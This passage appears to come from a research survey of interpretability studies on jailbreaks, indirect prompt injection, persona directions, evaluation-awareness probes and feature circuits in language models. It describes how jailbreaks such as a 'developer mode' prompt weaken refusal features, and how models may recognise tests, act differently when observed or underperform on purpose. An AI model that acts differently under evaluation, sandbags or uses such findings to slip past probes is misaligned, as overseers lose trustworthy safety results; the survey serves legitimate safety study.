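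Another failed attack shared no request with its harmless partner, yet the two graphs were still nearly identical in layers 0 to 5. Refusal may not develop that early in the model. The transcoders also used only about three features per token in several of these layers, so little could differ. Finally, the graphs link features only on the same token, so they cannot show attention heads moving information from the jailbreak text to the request.

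Setting the three strongest new features to zero did not restore refusal in any of the four successful attacks. Those three features made up only about 15% of the new activation, so this result is weak evidence about the other new features. The study found shifts in the features' activation levels and possible changes in their influence, but it did not measure correlations between features.

### Explaining one jailbreak at a time

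Averaging over many attacks may hide differences in how jailbreaks work, so Kumar and Ahuja use a method called LOCA to explain each successful jailbreak separately. LOCA compares a harmful request that the model refuses with a jailbreak version that it answers. It then searches for the smallest set of changes to the model's internal activity on the jailbreak version that makes the model refuse again.

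Each change LOCA makes sets the activity at one token, along the direction of one SAE feature, to its value in the refused version. LOCA estimates which change would bring the model's prediction for the first word of its reply closest to the original refusal. It makes that change, recalculates all the estimates and repeats.

In the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, six to eight changes in an early layer were enough on average to make the first word of the reply match the original refusal. In Gemma-3-27B, it took about nine changes from layer 36 onwards. Two earlier methods often failed even after 20 changes. The test checked only the first word, so a match doesn't guarantee that the model would refuse in full.

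One successful jailbreak told Llama to act as if it were in a special developer mode. Two changes in layer 11 restored the refusal by raising a feature that responds to harmful requests and lowering one that responds to harmless requests for code. Both changes shift a feature's activation level on particular tokens. In layer 3, LOCA needed five changes, and the researchers could not interpret the fifth.

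Recalculating after each change worked better than choosing all the changes at the start. This suggests that the effect of changing one feature depends on which others have already changed. Such interactions are a reason to study features together, but they can exist even when the correlations between features stay the same.

If different types of jailbreak work in different ways, pooling them could create a false correlation between features, just as mixing different kinds of text can. Each type therefore needs its own comparison.

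### Attention patterns and activity vectors

*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (Kadali and Papalexakis, 2026) compared jailbreaks with unrelated harmless prompts in eight models. It averaged attention over all heads and prompts, and measured the length of the activity vector at each token position. The averages looked broadly similar for the two kinds of prompt, with differences confined to certain layers and positions. Neither method measures correlations between features, because vector length measures the level of activity and attention patterns describe how information moves between tokens.

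They also looked for patterns shared by many prompts. If $x_{ntk}$ is the value of neuron $k$ at position $t$ of prompt $n$, they approximated it as

$$x_{ntk}\approx\sum_{r=1}^{20} a_{nr}\,b_{tr}\,c_{kr}$$

Each of the 20 patterns consists of weights $b$ for positions and $c$ for neurons, and $a_{nr}$ is the strength of pattern $r$ in prompt $n$. A classifier using these strengths separated jailbreaks from harmless prompts well, even in early layers. But the method uses the same neuron weights for every prompt, which treats the groups of neurons as fixed. The classifier can therefore use only level shifts, which are changes in the strength of whole groups.

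The separation also appeared in base models, which have not been trained to refuse, so it probably reflects at least partly the unusual wording or format of jailbreaks. To test a defence, Kadali and Papalexakis used a version of Llama-3.1-8B whose safety training others had removed. Skipping the layers whose activity most resembled that of a jailbreak blocked 78 of 100 jailbreaks and preserved normal answers to 94 of 100 harmless prompts. Skipping only the attention in those layers blocked 61 and preserved 92. The blocked counts include garbled replies, so the model may often have failed to answer rather than refused.

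### The shape of a cloud of activations

In *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2025) treated the activation vector on the last token of each prompt as one point, so thousands of prompts formed a cloud. They then used persistent homology, a method that links every two points closer than some distance $\varepsilon$ and gradually raises $\varepsilon$. At first every point is separate. As $\varepsilon$ grows, points join into larger groups, and loops of linked points form around empty spaces and later fill in. The method records the values of $\varepsilon$ at which groups merge and at which each loop appears and disappears.

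The study covered six models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, but it did not include ordinary jailbreaks. The main attack was indirect prompt injection, which hides instructions in a document the model has to read. For two of the models, the researchers also compared normal performance with deliberately poor performance, using a password in the prompt to switch between them.

When prompts contained hidden instructions, points generally joined at larger distances, meaning the cloud was more spread out. The cloud usually had fewer loops, which appeared later and lasted longer. The number of loops followed no consistent pattern in the largest model, and in two others one loop measure reversed in the last layer tested. A classifier separated normal from attacked clouds perfectly, but each cloud contained 4,096 prompts, so this doesn't mean it could detect a single attack.

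Persistent homology uses only the distances between points, so it cannot identify a shift in correlations or directions. If two features correlate at 0.6, flipping the sign of one changes the correlation to −0.6 without changing any distance. Rotating the whole cloud of points changes the direction of every concept, also without changing any distance. The attacked prompts also contained an extra task, and the added variety could itself spread the cloud out.

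Fay and colleagues came closer to measuring correlation by examining how the points around each prompt varied. They computed $(\lambda_2+\lambda_3+\dots)/\lambda_1$, where $\lambda_1$ is the variance in the main direction and $\lambda_2, \lambda_3,\dots$ are the variances in the others. In the middle layers, this ratio was higher than normal when the model followed or ignored the hidden instructions, and lower when it refused them. The covariance of the activity had therefore changed, but a change in the variance of a few features could produce the same result without any change in their correlations.

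### What a direct test would have to measure

The most consistent finding in these studies is that jailbreaks weaken some features, and they can weaken refusal features more than harm features. This should lower the correlation between refusal and harm features across a mixture of harmful and harmless requests, but none of the studies compared the correlation between the same two SAE features with and without a jailbreak.

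For example, suppose a harm feature and a refusal feature are both 1 unit higher on average for harmful requests, which make up half the set. If the two features vary independently within each kind of request, with a standard deviation of 0.5, their correlation across the whole set is 0.50. Now suppose a jailbreak reduces the differences to 0.9 and 0.6, matching the falls of 10% and 40% in Llama. The correlation drops to 0.34 solely because the average levels changed, since the features are still independent within each kind of request.

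A better test would use only harmful requests and measure whether those with more harm activation still have more refusal activation inside a jailbreak. Yeo and colleagues' experiments make a weaker correlation between harm and refusal activation plausible but don't establish it. The correlation can't be measured for features that never fire inside the jailbreak, such as 19 of the top 25 in Llama.

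Separating successful attacks from failed ones can also create correlations between features. Suppose an attack succeeds whenever a framing feature is stronger than a harm feature, and the two are independent and normally distributed with the same mean and spread. Their correlation is then 0.47 within each group but 0 across all attacks. Researchers should therefore measure the correlation over all attacks of a given type, whether or not they succeeded.

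The collection that Assogba and colleagues used may be large enough for a first test. Its 404 requests in each template would be enough to detect a correlation shift of about 0.14 from zero for a pair of features chosen in advance, if both features fire often enough for the usual formula to apply. The test still needs a set of harmless introductions of the same length.

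## Role-play and evaluation framing

Jailbreaks often ask a model to play a character, but a model can also take on a role gradually in an ordinary conversation. Other prompts contain signs that the conversation is a test. Researchers have studied both situations mainly by finding a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to a concept, such as factuality or "this is a test", and measuring how far the activations lie along it.

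### Facts that swap sides

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, measured how Gemma 3 27B represents true and false answers before and after a conversation. They wrote yes/no questions, half of which had "yes" as the correct answer. The model read each question once followed by "Yes" and once followed by "No", and they recorded the residual stream at the answer token. They then used logistic regression on 90% of the questions to find the weighted sum of activations that best separated true answers from false ones. The weights gave them a direction for factuality, which they checked on the remaining questions.

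If $s(q,a)$ is the score of answer $a$ to question $q$ along this direction, their summary measure is

$$\text{margin}=\sum_i \big[s(q_i,a_i^{+})-s(q_i,a_i^{-})\big]$$

where $a_i^{+}$ is the correct answer and $a_i^{-}$ the wrong one. The margin is positive when correct answers score higher and negative when the two have swapped sides.

The researchers first derived the direction from questions with no earlier conversation. When they told the model that it was "opposite day" and added two examples of reversed answers, true and false answers swapped sides along this direction. Ethical and unethical answers also swapped sides along an ethics direction found in the same way. The truth direction may therefore have tracked the answer that the situation called for, which is normally the true one. For the later experiments, the researchers added opposite-day examples to the training questions so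 that the direction had to pick out true answers whether or not the model was told to reverse its answers.

They then gave the model two prewritten conversations as if it had taken part in them. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness, and in the other, it teaches the user about chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The margin for general facts, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum, stayed roughly the same throughout, but the margin for questions on the conversation's topic changed sign. The model's answers also changed, as its accuracy shows.

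| Questions | No conversation | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

The result was similar when the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself instead of replaying it. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the margin swung back and forth as the model took each side. Stories had much less effect. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun left the margin almost unchanged, and one about a language model gaining consciousness moved it somewhat. This suggests that playing the speaker matters more than reading about the subject, although the stories and conversations also differed in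 content.

The changes were slightly weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and mostly absent in the 4-billion-parameter one. The opposite-day result was the same in Qwen3 14B, but the model answered consciousness questions at chance even without a conversation, so the researchers could not test it further. They used only a few conversations in all.

In a separate experiment, Lampinen and colleagues found a direction in the model's activations at the token just before the answer and shifted the activations along it. With no earlier conversation, this made the model say "yes" more often. The same shift made it say "yes" less often after the chakras conversation, but still more often after the consciousness conversation. So the same intervention may have opposite effects in different long conversations.

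General facts still separated correctly along the factuality direction after each conversation, so the results show that the answers on one topic moved, not that the direction itself reversed. Opposite day separates what is true from what a speaker says, but not from what a character treats as true. The direction could represent "true according to the current speaker", which would explain the swings in the scripted argument.

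The swap is a level shift for each answer, but over a set of answers it could be a correlation shift. Suppose an SAE feature fires only on the half of the answers that claim consciousness. Before the conversation, claims score −1 for factuality and denials score 1. Afterwards the scores are reversed. The average score is 0 both times, and the feature fires equally often, but its correlation with factuality goes from −1 to 1. In the real data, the average score also fell somewhat during the consciousness conversation. Lampinen and colleagues did not use SAE features, so we don't know which features would be involved.

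### A turned direction and a changed correlation

If a concept's direction does change, fixed SAE features can make the change look like a new link between two features. Take a plane in which feature 1 reads the horizontal coordinate and feature 2 the vertical one. A concept varies in strength $c$ from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation of 1, and its direction is at an angle $\theta$ to the horizontal. Each coordinate also has its own independent noise, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Ignoring the fact that SAE features cannot be negative,

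$$f_1=c\cos\theta+e_1,\qquad f_2=c\sin\theta+e_2$$

and the correlation between the two features is

$$r=\frac{\cos\theta\,\sin\theta}{\sqrt{(\cos^2\theta+0.25)(\sin^2\theta+0.25)}}$$

Suppose the concept lies along feature 1 in ordinary conversation, so that $\theta=0$ and $r=0$. If role-play rotates the concept's direction by 45°, $r$ rises to 0.5/0.75, or 0.67. The correlation rises because the same concept now registers on both features, not because the model has connected two concepts.

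A stable correlation also doesn't prove that the direction stayed the same, because a turn from 30° to 60° leaves $r$ at 0.61.

Researchers can tell the two kinds of shift apart if they have labelled examples of the concept. They can compare the directions estimated in each context. They can also predict each feature from the concept's strength, using a separate fit for each context, and subtract the prediction. In the example, the remaining correlation is zero at every angle. If the correlation still differs between contexts after this step, the turned direction alone cannot explain the difference.

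### Personas as directions

Persona vectors apply a similar approach to character traits. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the technique, which Chen and colleagues introduced. The method starts from a plain-language description of a trait, collects activity with and without the trait, and subtracts one average from the other. Researchers can use the resulting vector to monitor the level of the trait, to reduce it by subtracting the vector while the model runs, or to correct unwanted changes in character after fine-tuning. All of these uses depend on the activity's level along one direction.

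Some later studies compare the directions of different traits. In *PERSONA* (2026), the cosine similarity is 0.751 between the vectors for "calm" and "dependable", 0.635 between those for "outgoing" and "careless", and −0.714 between those for "calm" and "careless". *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) also reports overlapping trait directions. Forcing them all into right angles made steering much less effective, so the researchers separated only pairs with a similarity above 0.5.

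A cosine similarity between two directions is not a correlation between two activities. For directions $v_1$ and $v_2$ and activity $x$ with covariance matrix $\Sigma$,

$$\mathrm{corr}(v_1\cdot x,\;v_2\cdot x)=\frac{v_1^{\top}\Sigma\,v_2}{\sqrt{(v_1^{\top}\Sigma\,v_1)(v_2^{\top}\Sigma\,v_2)}}$$

This correlation equals the cosine only in special cases, such as when activity varies equally in every direction. Suppose activity varies this way in one context and the cosine is 0.75, so the correlation is also 0.75. If the standard deviation along the part of $v_2$ perpendicular to $v_1$ is twice as large in a second context, the correlation falls to 0.49, while the cosine stays the same. Tables of cosines therefore cannot show whether calm and dependable traits rise and fall together more in one context than in another.

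*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) comes closer by comparing trait directions under prompts that name the trait, a fictional character, or both. All three agreed with human ratings to some extent, and adding character information improved the match. Directions for the same trait calculated from different pairs of characters had a median similarity of 0.595, compared with 0.003 for different traits. Each trait therefore has a recognisable direction, but estimates of it depend considerably on which characters are used. The study compares the geometry of directions and does not measure how strongly traits vary together within a conversation.

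### The assistant axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped a much wider range of characters in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and asked the same 240 questions under each prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role. They discarded answers in which the model did not play the role, then averaged the model's internal activity over the rest to get a vector for each role.

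Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors differs most, needed only 4 to 19 components to explain 70% of the variance between roles. The first component ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to roles such as reviewer and consultant. It ordered the roles almost identically in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. The model's default assistant character lay near one end.

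The researchers defined the assistant axis as the model's average activity as the default assistant minus its average activity when fully playing other roles. They then measured its activity along this axis in simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. The value stayed in the assistant's range during coding and writing help, but fell when users discussed emotional problems or pressed the model about its own nature. The latest user message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's value, but only 10% of the variation in how much that value changed from the previous reply. The drift therefore seems to depend more on what the user has just written than on carry-over from the model's earlier replies.

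Lower levels on the axis went with more harmful answers. When the first turn assigned a role and the second made a harmful request, the level after the first turn correlated moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with the rate of harmful answers. The particular role also mattered, as the demon gave more harmful answers than the angel even though both were about equally far from the assistant. A defence that raised the level whenever it fell below a minimum reduced harmful answers to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on ability tests.

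Lu and colleagues tested relations between directions, such as the cosine between the assistant axis and each of 240 trait vectors, but not correlations between features within a role. Their principal components show that some features' levels tend to change together from role to role. But averaging all the answers for a role removes the variation within it, so the components cannot show whether two features are more strongly correlated when the model plays a ghost than when it plays a reviewer.

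Their design could be adapted to test this, since every role gets the same questions, but the model would also have to read the same written answers in every role. If each question gave one independent measurement, 240 questions would be enough to detect a correlation shift of about 0.18 from zero for a pair of features chosen in advance.

### Telling a test from real use

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. A model that behaves better in tests than in real use would make safety results misleading. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) looked for this distinction inside Llama-3.3-70B. They built directions from pairs of contrasting answers, such as "yes" and "no" to a question about whether the model was in an evaluation. They then scored other prompts by the average position of their tokens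 along each direction.

The main measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test prompt gets a more test-like score than a randomly chosen real-use prompt, where chance is 0.5. On questions from the Situational Awareness Dataset, the best probes from six training sets scored between 0.642 and 0.829, with the highest scores at layers 23 and 24 of 80. The probe used in later experiments scored 0.816. Classifying prompts by length alone scored 0.584, and counting special characters scored 0.598. The probe used in later experiments also classified 81%, 94% and 100% of prompts from three deception tests as test-like, but only 37% from a fourth.

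In the same year, Chaudhary and colleagues reported that the signal grows with model size as a power law. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, found no such pattern within the Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families. The table shows results for some of the 11 models. Depth is the position of the layer with the best AUROC, as a share of all layers, and accuracy is how often the model was right when asked directly whether a prompt came from a test.

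| Model | Best AUROC | Depth | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 0.970 | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.690 | 0.560 | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.754 | 0.021 | 62% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.885 | 77% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.304 | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 0.375 | 51% |

Early peaks in large models are weak evidence that they recognise tests sooner, although Manek suggests that larger models may represent the overall context earlier. Qwen 2.5 14B has 48 layers, so its peak at a depth of 0.021 is at the first layer, and Manek recorded the activity entering each layer before its attention heads act. At that point, each token's vector contains no information about the surrounding text. The probe's score is an average over individual tokens, so it can detect only the prompt's vocabulary there. Some of the smaller differences between models could also be noise, because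 with 200 prompts of each kind, an AUROC near 0.73 has a standard error of about 0.025.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) used prompts that differ less in vocabulary. The two prompts in each of its 16 pairs set the same task, but one announced a real user and the other an AI evaluator. Averaging the differences in activity across the pairs gave a direction that, in six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters, separated prompts in MASK, an honesty test, from real chats in WildChat. The best layer of each model scored above 0.7, though several layers of the Olmo models scored below chance. MASK and WildChat also differ in topic, style and length, and matching the training pairs does not remove these confounds.

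The Olmo models have public checkpoints from each stage of training, which let the researchers study the effect of fine-tuning. The base models already separated tests from chats. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, strengthened the signal and changed its direction. The cosine between the directions before and after was 0.72 in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.83 in the 32-billion-parameter model. Later training hardly moved the direction, with cosines of at least 0.998. These cosines compare versions of a model rather than contexts.

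### Format and subject matter

Tests often differ from chats in format as well as purpose. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the two by rewriting real user questions as multiple-choice questions or structured problems. A probe for Llama-3.1-8B, trained on ordinary benchmarks and chats, classified 94.5% of the rewritten questions as tests. It also missed every conversational test prompt. Rewriting the questions in formal language without the benchmark format had almost no effect.

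When the training data included all four combinations of format and purpose, the error on rewritten questions fell to 7.2%, and the probe recognised all the conversational test prompts. Devbunova treats this as evidence of a context signal that does not depend on format. But those conversational prompts all came from one dialogue dataset that also supplied training examples, so the probe could have learned to recognise that dataset's subjects and phrasing.

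*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar et al., 2026) ran the same control on 32 models by asking them to classify prompts. The best AUROC was only 0.622. Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 on ordinary transcripts to 0.508 with the control, because it classified mostly by format. In another test, rewriting the prompts disrupted the models' answers, but probes trained on the original wording still scored at least 0.98. The probes therefore didn't rely only on exact wording, but they could still have relied on subject matter, because the rewrites kept the same content.

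How test-like a transcript seems can depend on which model wrote it. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to classify conversations as tests or real use, and AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. In a separate comparison of real-use transcripts, the model that wrote them accounted for 11.25% of the variance in how test-like they seemed. Most of this came from writing style. Replacing up to nine of the last messages with another model's text did not remove the effect.

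### What the model represents and what it says

Models rarely mention being tested, even when probes can separate test prompts from real ones. Heidari and colleagues collected three replies to each of 1,000 MASK prompts and had GPT-5.4 rate how clearly each reply showed evaluation awareness. At least 93.9% of each model's replies got the lowest score. The rank correlation between the probe's scores and these ratings never exceeded 0.19 in absolute value, and random directions gave similar correlations in most models.

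This weak relationship partly reflects how rare the mentions are. If a share $p$ of replies mentions a test, and the probe ranks all of those replies above all the others, the highest possible rank correlation is

$$\rho_{\max}=\sqrt{3p(1-p)}$$

About 5% of Qwen3-32B's replies scored above zero, which limits the correlation to about 0.39 if each reply counts separately. The observed correlation was 0.188, nearly half that limit, but a random direction reached 0.134. For the Nemotron model, 0.17% of replies scored above zero, so the limit is only 0.07. The study therefore gives little support for a close link between the probe and the models' replies, but it couldn't have found a high correlation even if the link were perfect.

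A model's ability to recognize tests and its tendency to mention them unprompted can also move in opposite directions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites UK AI Security Institute results for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%, but spontaneous mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

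Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to print a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognised a test, without discussing the test in its reasoning. The sign gave them a label for awareness that the model does not put into words. They then tried to predict the sign from the model's internal activity before the sign appeared. Across four datasets, the best linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.661. Two newer methods, which translate internal activity into words, reached 0.717 and 0.632. All three worked poorly on at least one dataset.

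The researchers fitted these methods to the original model and applied them to the retrained one. If retraining changed the direction for tests, as supervised fine-tuning did in Olmo, the probes would work less well even though the model still represented the distinction. Refitting them on the retrained model would show how much of the failure comes from that change.

### Several abilities or one signal

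Nayan and colleagues argue that evaluation awareness covers several largely unrelated abilities. They compared six measures across their models, including classifying transcripts, recognising tests in an unusual format, and the accuracy of internal probes. Only one of the 15 pairwise correlations was significant: models that were better at classifying transcripts changed their behaviour less when a harmful request was framed differently (ρ = −0.79), even after accounting for model size.

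With 32 to 36 models, a correlation must exceed roughly 0.34 to be significant even without correction for multiple tests, so the study could have missed weak correlations. Noise also lowers correlations. If half the variation in each of two measures is noise, a perfect relationship between them appears as a correlation of about 0.5. A correlation that large would usually have been detectable here, however, and two of the most relevant correlations were slightly negative, those of transcript classification with recognising tests in an unusual format (−0.18) and with probe accuracy (−0.11).

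Donnelly and colleagues found that the section sign appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU exam questions but only 5.0% of answers to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. It tended to appear on prompts that the original model had described as looking like exam items, but not on those it had flagged as possible tests of its intentions. Part of this difference may come from training, because the researchers kept only test examples in which the sign had already appeared.

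Recognising a test is also different from acting on it. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five showed a compliance gap of more than 1% between contexts where they seemed to be observed and contexts where they did not.

The evidence for a single, roughly linear signal is that some directions transfer to new data and that intervening on them has broad effects. Heidari and colleagues derived a direction from just 16 pairs, and it also worked on a benchmark outside them. Shifting the models' activity along it towards the test side raised awareness ratings by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a three-point scale, depending on the model. Hua and colleagues, whose work Devbunova summarises, trained a model to behave differently in tests and found a direction whose removal suppressed the difference. Nayan and colleagues pushed Llama-3.1-8B along one direction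 at three layers, which changed its transcript classification, its answers to questions about tests and its compliance with harmful requests. Pushing it along random directions changed none of these.

The two positions are compatible because the correlations are across models, while the interventions change one model at a time. Each model could have one main signal for tests but connect it to different behaviours with different strengths. One model might mention the test without refusing more often, while another might do the reverse. Scores for the two behaviours would then be nearly unrelated across models, even though the same direction influenced both in each model.

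The evidence so far that models have several behavioural abilities is stronger than the evidence that a single internal signal produces them all. A direction that affects three tasks may not be the only one the model uses, and exam format and suspicious requests could have separate directions.

### What correlations could add

Correlations between features could show how a model's internal signal that it is being tested relates to its behaviour. The same probe score for this signal would have different implications for safety in two models if the feature were strongly correlated with a refusal feature in one and with neither refusal nor honesty features in the other. None of these studies measured such correlations.

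Simply comparing benchmarks with chats would give misleading correlations. Suppose a test feature fires on 80% of benchmark prompts and 10% of chats. A refusal feature fires on 80% of harmful benchmark requests, 1% of maths problems and 15% of chats, and the two features are independent within each group. The correlation between them (φ) is 0.46 in an equal mixture of harmful requests and chats, but −0.18 in an equal mixture of maths problems and chats. The sign of the correlation depends on the choice of benchmark, even though nothing in the model links the two features.

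Researchers could avoid this by applying the matched-prompt protocol to harmful requests, with introductions that suggest either a test or real use without setting a topic. They could then check whether the introductions that raise the test feature most also raise the refusal feature most. If this relationship were stronger among the test-like introductions than among the real-use ones, that would be evidence of a correlation shift.

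The introductions need their own controls. In Nayan and colleagues' experiment with 35 models, telling the model that a grader would assess its response lowered average compliance with harmful requests from 18.0% to 13.2%. Telling it that the situation was real lowered compliance more, to 12.2%. Both sentences may make the request seem serious, so a rise in refusal after a mention of grading may not come from recognising a test. In Donnelly and colleagues' model, a statement that the conversation was not an evaluation almost eliminated the section sign, but a statement that the model was in deployment had a much smaller effect, perhaps because a deployed model can still be tested.

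Finding a suitable test feature may be difficult too. In a small trial with Gemma 3 1B, Nayan and colleagues found SAE features related mainly to formatting and no clear feature for awareness. Nguyen and colleagues tried to use SAE features to restore the accuracy of a model they had told to do badly on purpose. Features related to tests and deception recovered up to a quarter of the lost accuracy, but one labelled as Japanese emoticons recovered almost as much. Correlations based on such labels could easily reflect layout or style.

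The role that a prompt assigns also complicates the study of honesty features. Lampinen and colleagues added a final exchange to the chakras conversation, in which the user told the model that it had been undergoing evaluation and asked it to report anything wrong with its answers. The model criticised what it had said, and the factuality margin for chakra questions moved much of the way back, though not to a clearly positive value. The margin for general facts fell at the same time. The exchange both mentioned evaluation and gave the model a new role as a critic. Separating their effects would require making the same request for criticism with and without the mention of evaluation.

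## Testing for causes, and uses in monitoring and steering

A correlation between a feature for recognising tests and a feature for refusal would not show that recognising a test makes a model refuse. A third feature, such as one for formal wording, could raise both. Many of the maps described so far compare SAE features within a single layer, where neither feature can act on the other. These features are computed from the same activation vectors, and while the model reads a given text, changing those vectors affects only later layers. A correlation between them must therefore come from something that influences both, or from the SAE itself.

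### An intervention in two contexts

To find out whether feature $i$ affects a feature $j$ in a later layer, researchers can set $i$ to a high value $h$, then to zero, and compare the resulting activations of $j$. The average effect over the $N_c$ prompts in context $c$ is

$$E_{ij}(c)=\frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{x\in c}\Big[f_j(x\mid f_i:=h)-f_j(x\mid f_i:=0)\Big]$$

Setting feature $i$ to $h$ means adding $(h-f_i)\,d_i$ to the model's activity, where $d_i$ is the feature's decoder direction. This leaves the rest of that layer's activity unchanged, including the part the SAE fails to reconstruct. Repeating the test with the same $h$ in a second context shows whether the effect differs between the two contexts.

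Suppose $i$ is a harm feature, $j$ is a refusal feature, and the bluntness of the request, $Z$, can influence both:

$$f_i=Z+e_i,\qquad f_j=b\,f_i+g\,Z+e_j$$

$Z$ and the two noise terms are independent and have a standard deviation of 1. For simplicity, the features can be negative.

| Context | $b$ (harm to refusal) | $g$ (bluntness to refusal) | Correlation | Effect of raising $f_i$ from 0 to 4 |
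|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.58 | 2 |
| B | 0.5 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 1.41 | 0.58 | 0 |

From context A to context B, the correlation disappears, but the harm feature affects the refusal feature exactly as before. Blunt wording now lowers refusal directly, which cancels out the correlation. From A to C, the correlation stays the same, but the effect disappears. C would be the worse surprise for a safety team, because the two features still rise together even though the harm feature no longer triggers refusal.

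$E$ can change even when the connection between the features stays the same. Suppose $f_j=\max(0,\;0.5f_i+u-3)$, where $u$ is the input from all other features. If $u=2$, raising $f_i$ from 0 to 4 raises $f_j$ from 0 to 1. If a jailbreak lowers $u$ to 0, the same intervention leaves $f_j$ at 0, even though the weight is still 0.5. Measuring the input to $j$ before the threshold would distinguish this case from a change in the weight.

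The value of $h$ should also be one that feature $i$ reaches in both contexts. Many of the features that Assogba and colleagues selected in Llama never fired inside the jailbreak, so setting them high there would put the model in an unusual state. The same intervention should be applied to random features as a control, as in Yeo and colleagues' experiments.

Causal effects can depend on context, as Lampinen and colleagues found when they steered a model after different conversations. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe two features that both fire on "green" when a model reads a question about the colour of grass. Suppressing the first changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the second changed nothing. But when the question asked for the hex code of green, suppressing the second feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

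### Tracing influence through feature circuits

A feature circuit is a set of features, with the connections between them, that accounts for a particular behaviour. Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, looked for the circuits that let Gemma-1 2B pick up a task from examples, as in "hot → cold, big → small, fast →". They scored each component $a$ by its indirect effect on a measure of performance $m$:

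$$\mathrm{IE}(m;a)=m\big(x\mid do(a=a')\big)-m(x)$$

The first term is the model's performance after an intervention sets $a$ to $a'$, and the second is its normal performance. The components with the largest effects form the circuit.

The researchers found features that detect the task and others that carry it out. The detection features fire on completed answers such as "cold", which account for 97% of their total activation. The execution features fire mostly on the arrows (90%), just before the model has to answer. When the researchers removed the detection features' directions, the matching execution features activated much more weakly in most tasks. The link was unusually weak in two tasks, including naming a person's profession.

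A map of features that fire on the same token would almost entirely miss this link, because the cause and its effect occur on different tokens. A map based on blocks of text would probably show it, but would also link any other features that respond to lists of examples. Kharlapenko and colleagues held the attention patterns fixed during the intervention, so they didn't measure any influence that works by changing where the model attends. They also didn't test whether the same pair of features interacts differently in another context.

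To check a circuit $C$, they set everything outside it to zero in the layers they searched and computed its faithfulness:

$$\frac{m(C)-m(\emptyset)}{m(M)-m(\emptyset)}$$

Here $M$ is the whole model and $\emptyset$ is an empty circuit, so a score of 1 means the circuit performs as well as the model. Circuits needed about 500 nodes to reach an average score of 0.6, where a node is one feature on one type of token, such as arrow tokens. Removing a task's most important nodes mainly harmed that task and closely related ones. Several features could often fill the same role, so removing only one could understate how much the role matters.

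### What causal tests cost

Measuring the correlations among 16,384 features on 100 prompts in each of two contexts takes 200 runs of the model. Testing the effects of each feature by setting it once to a high value and once to zero on the same prompts takes about 6.6 million runs, even though each run measures the effect on all later features at once. Testing only 100 features this way takes 40,000 runs.

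Kharlapenko and colleagues avoided most of this computation with attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate many effects at once. The estimates were worse in early layers, which was one reason they left out the first ten of the model's 18 layers. Wagle and colleagues studied jailbreaks with attribution graphs, which also rely on gradients. Both methods can be inaccurate when a large intervention pushes a feature across its threshold.

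Sparsely connected transcoders shift the work of narrowing down circuits to training, when they learn to let each feature depend on only a few earlier ones. Researchers can then read possible circuits from the remaining connections. But two dictionaries of 16,384 features have 268 million possible connections between them, and allowing fewer connections makes it harder to reproduce the model's activity. The allowed connections are also the same for every input, so a jailbreak can change which ones carry a signal but can't add new ones. If the method takes its attention patterns from the original model, it also doesn't explain how a jailbreak changes those patterns.

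Influence could instead be estimated separately for different kinds of activity. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, tried something similar. They started with a method that reads concepts from a layer using a Jacobian, a matrix of how much each output changes per small change in each input. They grouped the layer's activations into clusters, fitted a Jacobian to each cluster, and combined the Jacobians using learned weights. The readings improved, but mostly because the weights discarded clusters that gave poor ones. The combined matrix is also the same for every prompt. The improvement is therefore little evidence that influence differs between contexts.

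Co-activation may help researchers decide which features to test. Goel and colleagues ranked each feature's connections to later features using both the connection weights and how often the features fire together. They then assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, suppressing only one of the features changed the model's answer, and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features to identify it. A score of 0 means the right feature always ranked first, and random ordering would give 0.5. Claude scored 0.457 with example texts alone, 0.381 when it also saw the later features, and 0.355 when the output words that each feature promotes were added.

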